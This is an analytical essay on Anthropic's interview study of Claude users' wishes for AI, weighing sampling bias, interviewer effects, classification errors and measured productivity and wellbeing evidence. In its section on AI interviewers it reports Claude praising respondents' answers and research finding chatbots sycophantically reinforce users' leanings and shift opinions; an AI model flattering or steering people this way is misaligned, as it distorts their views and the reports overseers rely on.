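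About a third of people in the June survey hoped for shared prosperity, which doesn't fit either reading because it's about how other people fare. The nearest equivalent in December was societal transformation, the main wish of only 9.4%. June's question was about the economy, so it prompted more thoughts about who gets the money. People in June could also mention prosperity alongside hopes for their own work or free time, whereas the December figure counts only those whose main wish was for society rather than for themselves.

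## The objection that the ranking reflects who was asked and how

Both readings rest on the same nine percentages, which critics have reasons to distrust. The respondents were all active Claude users who volunteered. Claude interviewed them and sorted their answers, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the results. Professional excellence may therefore have ranked first because of who volunteered, or because of how Claude questioned them and classified their answers.

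Even commentators who admire the study accept part of this. Hybrid Horizons calls it "powerful pattern-finding, not a referendum on public opinion" and expects that results from the general population would look quite different. In a comment on the essay, a reader who has run large surveys inside software products argues that Anthropic overstates what the conversation added. In this reader's experience, people also give intensely personal answers to simple open questions when they are already absorbed in a product and believe their feedback will shape it.

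Cotter, De and Kumar (2026) object to the use of an AI interviewer, arguing that AI can't connect with people the way human researchers can. They also point out that "qualitative" describes a study's purpose as well as its data, and that qualitative research is useful for understanding people's lived experience. The purpose of a ranking of nine percentages is counting, so it matters a great deal who is in the sample.

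### Chance, and who accepted the invitation

Sampling error is the difference that chance makes when a survey reaches some people and not others. For a share p of n randomly chosen people, the usual 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.188 and n = 80,508, this is 0.27 percentage points. The margin on the 5.1-point lead over personal transformation is about 0.4 points, so chance could not have swapped first and second place, though it could easily have swapped second and third.

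However, the formula for the margin of error only works if researchers picked people at random. Anthropic invited everyone with an eligible personal account and interviewed those who accepted, so the sample has selection bias if people with some wishes were more likely to accept than others. A bigger sample would reduce the margin of error without correcting this bias.

It wouldn't take an extreme bias to change the order. In the study, 1.37 times as many people wanted professional excellence as personal transformation. If users who wanted professional excellence were 37% more likely to be in the study than those who wanted personal transformation, the two wishes would be equally common among Claude users in general. If users who wanted professional excellence were twice as likely to be in the study as everyone else, their true share would be about 10.4%, and professional excellence would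 tie with societal transformation for fifth place.

These rates are invented, and the real bias could run in either direction. Anthropic notes that people use Claude disproportionately for coding, so its users are probably more likely than other chatbots' users to have work on their minds. But the study left out Claude for Work, so people who use Claude only through their employer didn't see the invitation. They seem especially likely to want help with their jobs. People with very busy jobs may also have been less willing to spend 10 to 15 minutes on an interview.

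### What the American public hopes for

At almost the same time, Anthropic was surveying people who might never have used AI. *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) covers 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, whom the polling firm YouGov questioned online between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Anthropic weighted the answers to match the US population on state, age, gender, education, and race and ethnicity, giving more influence to people from groups underrepresented in the sample. The national margin of error is 0.6 points.

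The most common hope in the survey was curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's, which 48% of people put among their top three. Helping people with disabilities came second at 36%, and technological progress and making life easier tied for third at 23%. Therapy and reducing loneliness were near the bottom. In the interviews, by contrast, only 9.4% of people named solving society's problems as their main wish, while personal transformation, which includes emotional support, came second.

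The 48% and 18.8% aren't on the same scale. The survey let people choose three hopes from a list of 17, whereas Claude asked an open question and Anthropic counted one wish per person. If everybody used all three choices, the average hope on the list would get 17.6%, compared with 11% for the average vision in the interviews. A list also reminds people of things they might not have thought of, and few people would readily skip a cure for Alzheimer's once they saw it there. The difference therefore doesn't show that Claude users care less about cancer patients than other people do.

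The two questions also differed in scope, since the survey's was about what people hoped AI would deliver for anyone, while Claude's was about what AI could help them with in their own life. A healthy accountant can hope that AI cures Alzheimer's and still ask for help with invoices when the question is about their own life.

The survey's questions about work are closer to professional excellence. YouGov listed 14 workplace tasks and asked people how much AI involvement they would prefer for each in their own job. For most tasks, a majority wanted none. Three-quarters of Americans thought AI was at least as good as humans at research. Yet nearly half wanted no AI involvement even in the tasks they thought it did best, such as research and data analysis.

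This is a good reason not to extend the 18.8% to the general public. It doesn't show that the wish is rare, though, because someone who wants AI to do only their expense reports would also answer "none" for most tasks. People were more willing to have AI involved in tasks they thought it did well, so some of their reluctance may come from doubt about its abilities. The workers in Shao and colleagues' survey, who were told to assume AI had those abilities, favoured automating nearly half of the tasks.

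In the same survey, about 6% of Americans used AI every day both for work and in their personal lives. These heavy users were more often young, male, urban, employed and college-educated than other Americans. Nearly two-thirds said they were among the first to try new technology or adopted it early, compared with 30% of the public, and they worried less about every harm the survey listed. People who agree to be interviewed by Claude probably resemble this group more than they resemble the average American.

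YouGov asked 2,717 of these heavy users to choose from the same 17 hopes, so comparing their choices with everyone else's would show how much heavy use matters when the question stays the same. If heavy users also put curing diseases first, most of the gap between the two rankings would probably come from the difference in questions.

The Public Record also has selection problems. YouGov's respondents belong to an online panel, and weighting can correct only for the characteristics it includes. People who sign up for online surveys may feel differently about technology from others of the same age and education. The survey also covers only the United States, while about 57,000 of Claude's interviewees were from outside North America.

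### What an AI interviewer does to the answers

Few researchers have compared AI and human interviewers directly. In *Can AI interview?*, Rogers and Carlsen (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either an AI or a human with some interview training. The humans got longer answers, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Only students in the AI group skipped questions. Rogers and Carlsen conclude that AI interviewing is viable for large studies, although an experiment with 41 people could easily miss a moderate difference. The AI interviewer was also a small model run on local computers, so the result may not apply to Claude.

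Open interviews seem to reveal things that lists leave out. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, combined an AI interview about migration policy with a standard questionnaire for 571 people in Germany. People with similar attitudes on the questionnaire thought about migration in very different ways. This supports Anthropic's decision to ask about wishes in an open conversation, since a list would have contained only the wishes its researchers had thought of.

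But the results of an AI interview can depend on the model. Shortly before the main study, OpenAI released GPT-5, and Wuttke and colleagues tried it in place of GPT-4o. The interviews became much worse. GPT-5 didn't keep the conversation focused and asked so many follow-up questions that the interviews ran far too long, so the researchers went back to GPT-4o. A different version of Claude might have got somewhat different answers from the same 80,508 people.

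In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) analyzed, turn by turn, how a voice bot with a simple prompt interviewed 15 students about AI tools. The bot asked for an example or more detail about what the student had just said in only 21 of its 428 turns. It was prompted to ask one question at a time, but 28.7% of its turns that contained a question contained more than one, and students often answered only the first. When the bot acknowledged answers, it also tended to evaluate them.

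Claude was much better at following up in *anthropic research subject #80,508*, where it built nearly every question on the developer's last answer. But it still asked two questions at once and praised the answers. In one message, it asked both what the "meat of an issue" looked like for the developer and what handing over the smaller tasks would "free you up to actually do". It called one answer "a powerful image" and another "beautifully articulated". Such praise may keep people talking, but it could also signal which answers the interviewer likes.

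The phrase "free you up" implies a particular kind of wish, in which AI takes over one thing so the person can turn to another. Professional excellence and time freedom have this form, while learning and societal transformation usually don't. The developer had already complained that small tasks kept them from the part where they added the most value, so Claude was following their lead in this case. But if Claude asked people with vaguer wishes the same thing, it may have steered some of them towards the top category, though one transcript can't show how often this happened.

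It can also be hard to tell whose idea a wish was. Claude selected the published quotations from respondents' words, and Anthropic's staff checked them. The examples in the category definitions, such as "reducing mental burden" under life management, are part of Anthropic's description. During an interview, a wish can become partly Claude's, as when Claude summed up the visual effects artist's hope as freeing "mental bandwidth" and the artist agreed. The classifiers categorised whole conversations, so Claude's summary may have influenced which category they assigned to the artist.

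The best evidence that such conversations can change people's answers is a randomised experiment with 2,243 Americans. Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, asked about immigration and tariffs. Some people only rated a policy, some rated it and then answered a fixed question about why, and others talked to an AI interviewer before or after rating it. People wrote more than twice as many words in the AI interviews as in response to the fixed question, and gave an average of 0.75 more reasons on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs.

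People who talked to the AI first were also more supportive of letting undocumented immigrants stay, by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale, but there was no such shift for tariffs. Austin and colleagues repeated the rating questions later in the survey. People who talked to the AI between the two ratings were more likely to change their rating than people who only rated the policies, by 13 percentage points for immigration and 8 for tariffs. The fixed question had a smaller effect, of 6 and 3 points, and the 3 could be due to chance. So having to explain an opinion probably changes some answers, and a conversation changes more.

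Anthropic treats the hope that came out in the follow-up questions as the real one behind the first answer. The experiment suggests that some people may instead have formed that hope during the interview. Someone could sincerely want better work at the start and more time with family at the end. Wishes about one's own life may be more stable than opinions on tariffs, but people had probably given little thought to what they would do with a magic wand.

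Two studies of ordinary chatbot conversations, not interviews, give further reason for caution. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that talking to a language model shifted people's opinions even when the model had no instructions to persuade them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that an ordinary chatbot tended to raise points in favour of whatever the user already leaned towards. An interviewer with this tendency would reinforce a person's first wish. Claude's question about the larger hope pushed people beyond their first wish, so the two effects might partly cancel out.

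People may also have given answers that made them look good. According to *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of research on AI voice interviewers, people disclosed more about themselves to more conversational chatbots but also gave slightly more socially desirable answers. Wanting more meaningful work sounds better than wanting to get rich, so this might have raised professional excellence a little at the expense of financial independence. But wanting to cure diseases sounds better still, so the same bias would probably have raised societal transformation too, and it came only sixth.

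### How many sorting mistakes it would take

Even if every respondent would have given a human the same answers, Claude could have sorted those answers wrongly. Suppose it put some people under professional excellence who belonged under personal transformation. Correcting each mistake would move one person from the first category to the second, shrinking the lead by two. The lead is about 4,100 people, so about 2,050 such mistakes would erase it, which is 13.6% of the professional excellence answers, or roughly one in seven.

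Other kinds of mistake would have to be more common to change which category ranks first. Time freedom is perhaps the easiest category to confuse with professional excellence, since both start with AI taking over routine work. The two would tie, at around 15% each, if about one in five professional excellence answers belonged under time freedom. If the misplaced answers were spread evenly across all eight other categories, nearly one in four professional excellence answers would have to be misplaced for the category to lose its lead.

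These calculations assume that the mistakes go one way. If Claude confused two categories at the same rate in both directions, the larger one would lose more people than it gained, and the published lead would be too small. For example, if it put 10% of the people in each of the top two categories into the other, the true lead would be 6.4 points instead of 5.1. Random errors therefore can't explain why professional excellence came first. To produce that result by mistake, Claude would have to consistently put people in that category who belonged in others.

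Such a tendency could also have worked against professional excellence. About 24% of the people under personal transformation wanted a partner for thinking and working things through. If all of them had wanted this for their jobs, moving them to professional excellence would increase its lead to 11.7 points.

Austin and colleagues give some idea of how well language models do this kind of work. They had a model label the reasons people gave for their opinions, then checked 300 of the labels. Four were clearly wrong and 16 were doubtful. Together these make up under 7% of the labels checked, about half the rate that would erase the lead. But deciding whether someone gave a certain reason is easier than deciding which of nine wishes mattered most to them.

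The same model was poor at judging how common each reason was from an overall reading. It rated concern for families as "high" in prevalence and the lack of a criminal record as "medium", when the actual figures were 13.5% and 48.6%. It also listed security vetting as a separate reason, although this was probably the same as checking for a criminal record. For its ranking, Anthropic instead had Claude classify each interview and then counted the results, which is the method that worked well for Austin and colleagues.

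However, using Claude for both the interviews and the sorting makes a consistent error somewhat more likely. If Claude tends to interpret vague wishes as wishes for more meaningful work, it could have nudged people in that direction during the interviews and then read their answers the same way when sorting them. Human readers could check the sorting by labeling a random sample of interviews without seeing Claude's labels. About 500 interviews from the professional excellence category would be enough to estimate the share Claude mislabeled to within roughly three percentage points. Checking whether Claude nudged people would require new interviews with a different interviewer.

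### Anthropic's answers

Anthropic raises some of these problems itself. It says the respondents were active users who had already found enough value in AI to keep using it, and that asking for a positive vision first may have led them to dwell on the positive. It calls it "perhaps unsurprising" that professional excellence came first, given how heavily people use AI for work. In its April analysis, Anthropic adds that its measures reflect only what people mentioned.

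Anthropic's main reply is that the design of the interview "can't explain everything". It found that people who mentioned a benefit of AI, such as emotional support, were unusually likely to mention the matching harm, such as emotional dependence. Anthropic argues that if the order of the questions had caused this, the effect should have been about equally strong for every pair. Instead, people mentioned both sides between 1.6 and 3.0 times as often as expected, depending on the pair. This is a reasonable defence of the findings about benefits and harms, but it doesn't support the ranking of wishes much, because a biased sample or classifier could favour one wish without affecting those pairs.

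Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells Claude to employers, who would presumably be glad to hear that workers want AI to make them better at their jobs. Its terms allow it to use the December answers to improve its products, so it has a reason to want accurate answers as well as flattering ones. It has published many unflattering ones, including a respondent's complaint that Claude reinforced their narcissism. The Public Record reports that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey.

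Outside researchers could settle more of this if they could reclassify the December interviews. Anthropic released the transcripts of its 1,250-person pilot, but those interviews were about work and can't be used to check the nine visions. In a separate pilot in 2026, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR study roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude through a privacy-preserving tool. Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, potential misuse, confidential information and accuracy. A similar arrangement for the interviews would largely answer the complaint that Anthropic is reporting on its own product.

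Professional excellence was probably the most common main wish among the people Claude interviewed, given Anthropic's nine categories. It is more certain that no single wish dominated, since for professional excellence to be the main wish of half the respondents, Claude would have to have missed it in 38% of the other interviews. Whether it also comes first among Claude users in general is uncertain, because nobody knows how the people who ignored the invitation would have answered. Anthropic's Economic Index Survey can't resolve this, since it too depends on which Claude users chose to respond. There is no good basis for saying that professional excellence is what the public most wants from AI.

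## Whether users say AI already gives them what they want

After people described their wish, Claude asked, "Has AI ever taken a step towards that vision for you?" About 81%, or roughly 65,300 people, said yes.

This question sets a low bar, since "ever" includes even one occasion and "a step" includes any progress. For example, the visual effects artist wanted an assistant to keep their whole life in order, and the step they described was a single render started from a phone, which was useful but left most of the wish unmet. Someone who hopes AI will cure a disease could also truthfully answer yes because it once helped them understand a medical paper. The share of people whose wish AI has fulfilled must be lower than 81%, perhaps much lower, but the interview had no set question about it.

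Anthropic sorted the answers by what AI had done, with a separate category for people who said it hadn't delivered. The seven shares add up to 100%.

| Category | Share | What people described |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Productivity | 32.0% | AI sped up their work or took over repetitive tasks such as drafting, summarising and processing data |
| AI hasn't delivered | 18.9% | AI fell short, couldn't yet do what they wanted, or they weren't using it for that |
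| Cognitive partnership | 17.2% | AI helped them brainstorm, refine ideas or work through a problem |
| Learning | 9.9% | AI taught them a skill or subject |
| Technical accessibility | 8.7% | AI let them build something previously out of reach, such as an app by someone who can't program |
| Research synthesis | 7.2% | AI helped them digest large amounts of information |
| Emotional support | 6.1% | AI gave them personal guidance or a place to talk without being judged |

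Productivity accounts for about two-fifths of the successes. The categories describe the help people got, which can differ from what they wanted it for. A software engineer in Japan said AI had surpassed human quality in a business task for the first time, and that day they left work on time and picked up their daughter from daycare. Anthropic counts this as productivity, though the wish behind it sounds more like time freedom. A healthcare worker living in a homeless shelter in the United States had brainstormed with AI about branding a digital marketing business. That counts as cognitive partnership, but they wanted to sort out their finances and get a house.

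Some people described more than "a step". A mute office worker in Ukraine built a text-to-speech bot with Claude and could now talk with friends in almost real time, which the worker had dreamed about and thought impossible. Another Ukrainian learned two programming languages with Claude's help and got a junior job at a company whose staff could defer military mobilisation.

The 18.9% covers several kinds of disappointment, so it isn't quite a failure rate. One person in Germany wanted AI to clean windows and empty the dishwasher so they could paint and write poetry, and complained that it was currently the other way round. More accurate answers from a chatbot wouldn't meet that wish. Others in this group had received wrong or unreliable output, and some weren't using AI for their wish at all.

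### What the 81% says about professional excellence

Anthropic's article doesn't break the 81% down by vision, so we can't assume it applies to the people who wanted professional excellence. AI hadn't delivered for 18.9% of people, and 18.8% wanted professional excellence. Based on these totals alone, the two groups could be nearly identical or not overlap at all, so the success rate for professional excellence could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

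Neither extreme is plausible. The healthcare worker whose documentation no longer weighs on them is clearly a success, and there are surely others. A reasonable guess is that the rate is above 81%, because chatbots already did drafting and data processing fairly well in December 2025, while goals like ending poverty remained unmet. But people with demanding jobs may be harder to please.

Even a known rate would not show whether these people used the time saved for more valuable work, which was half of what they wanted. A developer who finishes a feature in hours instead of days is more productive, whether they spend the rest of the week on a difficult design problem or on five more features.

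### How much more productive people say they are

Anthropic's April analysis of the same interviews gives a rough idea of the size of the gains. The average productivity rating was 5.1 out of 7, where 2 means no change, and Anthropic describes this as "substantially more productive". About 3% of people reported no change or a loss. One person who scored 2 had used AI to fix code on a website, but it took several passes to get it right.

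Another 42% gave no clear indication, and the average presumably leaves them out. The interview had no set question about productivity, so they may have become more productive without saying so. If none of them had, giving them all a 2 would lower the average to about 3.8, which is still a gain, though a much smaller one.

Among people who explicitly mentioned effects on productivity, 48% described a wider scope, meaning they could do new kinds of work, and 40% described greater speed, like the accountant whose two-hour financing task now took 15 minutes. Others described better quality, often from more thorough checks of code or contracts, and a few mentioned cost, including someone who couldn't afford to hire a social media manager.

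Gains in speed on existing tasks are closer to professional excellence than gains in scope. Many of the scope gains went to people like the "non tech guy" who now builds software, which is closer to doing expert work without being an expert. But some scope gains may be closer to professional excellence, such as when a professional now has time for a kind of analysis they always had to skip.

By Claude's reading of the interviews, the largest gains were in management occupations, though most of these respondents were entrepreneurs building a business with Claude. Computer and mathematical jobs came next. Scientific and legal jobs, two of the most traditional professions, had the mildest gains. Pay doesn't explain the mild gains in science and law, since people in the highest-paid occupations reported some of the largest gains even when Anthropic left out computing jobs.

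In its Economic Index Survey, published in June 2026, Anthropic asked people directly about their work. Of the respondents, 86% reported gains in speed, 82% in scope and 69% in quality, and 27% reported saving money on services they would otherwise have bought. The speed figure is about twice April's, and the scope figure is nearly twice April's. Much of the difference is probably due to the method, because people who are asked directly can report gains they wouldn't think to mention in a conversation about their hopes. The June sample also left out infrequent users, and the models had improved in the meantime. Speed came slightly ahead of scope this time, unlike in April, so their order doesn't seem very robust.

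The June percentages show how many people gained but not how much. Someone who saves ten minutes a week and someone who does their job in half the time both count towards the 86%.

In about a quarter of the December interviews, people indicated who benefits from their use of AI. Most of them said they benefited themselves, through faster tasks, wider scope or freed-up time, but 10% said employers or clients were asking for more work and getting it. Among early-career workers, 60% said they personally benefited, compared with 80% of senior professionals. This may be because senior people have more say over how they use the time they save. If so, professional excellence may be easier to reach for people already established in their profession.

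### Time saved and time lost

Saving time was the benefit people mentioned most. Half of the December respondents mentioned it, 37% from experience and 13% as something they expected. By comparison, 18% mentioned what Anthropic calls "illusory productivity", where AI wastes time or increases the pace of work, and almost all of them spoke from experience. (The article's text gives 19%, presumably because of rounding.) Slightly more than twice as many people had therefore seen AI save time as had seen illusory productivity. Some people are counted in both groups, and "experience" includes things people had watched happen to others.

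Anthropic paired benefits of AI with harms. In most pairs, people who mentioned the benefit were more likely to have experienced it than people who mentioned the harm, who were more often only imagining it. Time is an exception, since about three-quarters of those who mentioned saving time had seen it happen, compared with over nine in ten of those who mentioned losing it.

Illusory productivity covers two different problems. In the first, AI doesn't save time, because checking its work takes as long as doing the task. One American said an assistant that sounds sure but is often wrong creates a permanent "fact-check tax" instead of freeing attention. In the second, AI does save time, but the person doesn't get to keep it. A freelance software engineer in France said the ratio of work to rest "hasn't changed at all", and that you have to run faster and faster to stay in place. Better models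 should help with the first problem, but they could make the second worse.

Self-employed people were the most likely to mention both saving and losing time. Anthropic attributes this to their having no institution to protect them from the new pace, so they experience both the gains and the pressure.

In Anthropic's April analysis, a software developer said that when AI arrived, project managers started assigning harder and harder tickets (pieces of programming work) and bugs. On paper, this is the professional excellence that the largest group of users wanted, since AI had taken the easy work and left the complex problems to the human, but the developer didn't sound pleased. Routine tasks may give people some rest between the hard ones, and it probably also matters whether someone chose the harder work or was assigned it by a manager.

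### Unreliability, and the odd case of lawyers

Decision-making was the only area where Anthropic found more people raising the harm than the benefit. Of all respondents, 22% said AI helped them make better decisions, or would, while 37% said its unreliability got in the way. Most people in both groups were speaking from experience (19% of all respondents for better decisions and 29% for unreliability). A researcher in the United States described getting caught in "a large, slow hallucination", a series of confident answers that were consistent with each other but subtly wrong. A parent in Brazil, by contrast, said AI had helped the family understand which condition their son had after several confusing diagnoses.

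The 37% and the 26.7% in Anthropic's list of concerns come from different classifiers, and the 26.7% covers only answers to the question about concerns. Someone who mentions earlier that AI keeps inventing references, but answers that question by saying they worry about mass unemployment, would count towards the 37% but not the 26.7%. So the figures don't show that concern grew, and adding them would count many people twice.

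More people had experienced unreliability than said AI hadn't delivered, so some must have found AI unreliable and still felt that it had taken a step towards what they wanted.

People in law, finance, government and healthcare raised these issues at nearly twice the average rate. Nearly half of lawyers had experienced AI's unreliability themselves, compared with 29% of all respondents. But lawyers were also the most likely to report that AI had helped them make better decisions.

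This may be partly because lawyers are good at noticing errors. They read closely for a living, and an invented court case is easy to look up and embarrassing to cite. People in other jobs may receive just as many wrong answers but notice fewer of them.

The mild productivity gains in law fit this pattern too. A lawyer who asks AI for objections to an argument can ignore the bad ones, and a single good one may improve the decision. But a lawyer who asks AI to review a long contract by fixed rules has to trust it on every clause or read the whole contract again. In some professions, AI may therefore help more with hard questions than with routine ones, which is roughly the reverse of the division of labour that users who want professional excellence have in mind. This is a guess from a few percentages and quotations, and the interviews took place in December 2025, so the complaints are about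 the models available then.

### How the speedups compare with those of other workers

Claude users who volunteer for an interview probably get more out of AI than most people do. An August 2026 survey, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues), gives some idea of what other workers report. It asked US adults and Anthropic staff mostly the same questions. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff.

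The accountant and the software engineer who cut a 173-day process to 3 days would both easily count among the 26%. So at least some ordinary workers report speedups as large as the ones Anthropic quotes, but about three-quarters of those who use AI at work don't. We can't calculate an equivalent percentage for Claude users in general, because neither the 1–7 ratings from April nor the yes-or-no gains from June convert into time saved. Claude users would probably fall somewhere between the two groups.

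These speedups apply to tasks that suit AI, and a job usually includes many others. Suppose the suitable tasks take up four hours of a 40-hour week. Doing them in a quarter of the time saves three hours, or 7.5% of the week. That is worthwhile, but far less than someone who heard only "four times as fast" would expect. If those tasks took up half the week, the saving would be 15 hours.

According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report on a PyTorch forum, the samples were 10,980 US adults and 1,334 staff, and the two groups largely agreed about what AI can do today. Different opinions of AI's current abilities are therefore unlikely to explain the gap in speedups. The type of work and people's practice at handing tasks over probably explain more of it. Anthropic's staff also have a stake in the technology, and anyone can misjudge how long a task would have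 taken without AI.

### Whether AI helps people live better

In March 2026, Anthropic announced that its next interview study would look at whether Claude was making people's lives better in the ways they wanted. *Wellbeing and AI use*, which Anthropic published on 2 December 2026, found that people's wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude.

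*Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) describes a survey of 2,192 users in March. Anthropic followed up with 624 of them in September and matched their answers to usage data. People rated their life satisfaction, their relationships, how capable they felt and how well they knew themselves. Just under 70% said life was going well or very well, close to the figure for the general public.

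On Claude.ai, active minutes, active days and the number of conversations had almost no relationship with any of the four scores. People who used AI more deliberately and less out of habit scored higher on all four. The correlation was 0.36 for self-knowledge, 0.29 for relationships, 0.21 for capability and 0.17 for life satisfaction, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The last of these is weak, with deliberate use accounting for only about 3% of the variation in life satisfaction. It may also not be an effect of AI, because people whose lives are going well probably use most things more deliberately.

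Life satisfaction barely changed over the six months. We can't infer much from this about whether AI improves people's lives, because everyone in the study was already using Claude in March and any improvement could have come before then. The study also had no comparison group of non-users.

The only score that fell was capability, from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. Among people aged 18 to 24 it fell by 0.27, and a quarter of them said AI had made one of their skills worse, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over. *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the item that fell most was "I am building new skills and knowledge". This is discouraging for people who want professional excellence, which includes mastering a profession. But greater use of Claude didn't explain the fall, and people whose use increased over time felt slightly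 more capable. Anthropic suggests that the time of year may have contributed, since many young people start a course or a job in September and may feel unprepared.

People were more positive about particular skills. *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a summary on another Chinese site, 虎嗅网, reports that 80% of those interviewed about their skills had improved one or gained a new one, though 69% of the new skills relied on AI. Someone who can write software only with Claude has gained a useful ability, but it's debatable whether they have mastered anything.

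Outside researchers had doubts about the study. Only 28% of the March group answered the second survey, and Anthropic wrote its own questions. Faisal reports that Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers, said it would have been "fairly easy" to use measures that psychologists had already validated. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, pointed out Anthropic's conflict of interest but said the results matched his own observations.

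Unlike Anthropic's study, an experiment can show cause and effect. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Most of these users might want professional excellence from AI, since 84.4% said they used it most often for productivity. Those who gave it up for two weeks became less lonely than the others (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). They also saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they went back to AI.

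The evidence is only moderately strong, because a p-value of 0.03 is only a little below the usual threshold of 0.05, and participants knew whether they had given up AI. The result also doesn't show that people are better off without AI overall, because someone can be less lonely and further behind at work. But it's a more direct test than Anthropic's finding that relationship scores held steady for six months. If AI had already made Claude users a little lonelier before March, their scores would still have held steady afterwards.

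The participants' descriptions suggest how this could happen. During the two weeks, they asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. A junior accountant who asks Claude a routine question instead of a colleague saves the colleague ten minutes, but the two don't talk.

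## Whether measured results match what users report

AI delivers professional excellence only if it does routine tasks faster than people can, the results are good enough to use, and people spend the time they save on more valuable work. Users' own reports are weak evidence for this because it's hard to judge how long a task would have taken without AI. Researchers have measured speed fairly often, quality less often, and the use of saved time least often.

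### Speed in accounting, law and medicine

In Anthropic's interviews, an accountant reported cutting a financing task from two hours to 15 minutes. Field data suggest that accountants do save time, but can't confirm a figure like that. Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, surveyed 277 accountants and analysed data from 79 small and mid-sized firms. Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week, and firms finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner. However, the accountants and firms chose whether to use AI. If the better-organised ones adopted it first, some of the difference existed before they did.

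*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025) avoided this problem by assigning AI at random. In the study, 127 law students were given six legal tasks, such as analysing a complaint and drafting a persuasive letter. They worked without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal tool that looks up sources before it answers. AI raised productivity in five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% depending on the task and tool. These are large gains from models that are now about two years old. But students doing set exercises have no long history with a client or a case, so a practising lawyer might gain less.

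Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, tested AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. They randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to neither for two months. Relative to the control group, physicians given Nabla cut the time they spent on notes by 9.5%. Those given Microsoft's DAX Copilot cut it by 1.7%, which could easily be chance. But physicians used the scribes in only about three in ten visits. If Nabla's whole reduction came from those visits, it cut the time per note in them by roughly a third.

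The healthcare worker Anthropic quotes talked more about mental pressure than about time, and an AI scribe may ease that pressure even when it saves little time. In a randomised trial with 66 clinicians in Wisconsin, Afshar and colleagues (2025) found that a scribe reduced exhaustion and disengagement from work.

### Developers who felt faster but were slower

The best-known evidence against trusting people's own estimates is a study by the evaluation organisation METR. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) followed 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, each taking about two hours, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. Listing the tasks beforehand meant that nobody could appear more productive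 by splitting a job into smaller tasks. When allowed AI, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Suppose a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI. The developers predicted it would take 76 minutes with AI, and after the study they believed it had taken 80, but it actually took 119. Outside economists predicted 61 minutes, and outside machine learning researchers predicted 62.

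Screen recordings partly show where the time went. With AI, the developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also lost more time on tasks they knew well. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

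This makes small self-reported gains hard to trust. The developers' actual time with AI was about 1.5 times what they thought it was (119 divided by 80). If Claude's users misjudged their time by the same factor, anyone who felt that AI saved them less than a third of their time could have been slower. Larger gains would be smaller than reported but still real. The accountant, for example, would still have cut the time for the financing task by about four-fifths. The study of 16 programmers shows that an error of this size is possible, but not how badly accountants judge their time.

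Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from the 19% slowdown they measured. Their developers were working on huge, mature projects that they knew better than any AI could, and a programmer starting something new might have gained a lot. Two earlier experiments found speedups of 56% and 21%, but on artificial tasks. The slowdown is therefore a finding about expert programmers using models from the first half of 2025, which are now far behind the best.

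### What newer models changed

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, four months before Anthropic's interviews, so it is the closest in time to what the users were describing. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers from the first study now took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both results are compatible with no effect.

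The experiment also had a problem that says something about AI's value. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The ones who refused were probably those who gained the most from it, so the experiment most likely underestimated the speedup. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up, and it struggled to time people who ran several AI agents at once. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without waiting for instructions at each one.)

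METR then tried other methods. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a language model read summaries of coding sessions and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. This method doesn't require people willing to work without AI, but it can overstate the benefit. If an engineer has an agent build a dashboard they would never have built themselves, the method still counts the hours it would have taken them as time saved.

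The most recent experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compared two Claude models. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. This was a pilot with a single task, and a program's running time is unusually easy to measure and improve. Still, if a change of model alone can nearly halve the time an expert needs, the slowdown of early 2025 is weak evidence about similar work today.

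### From faster tasks to finished work

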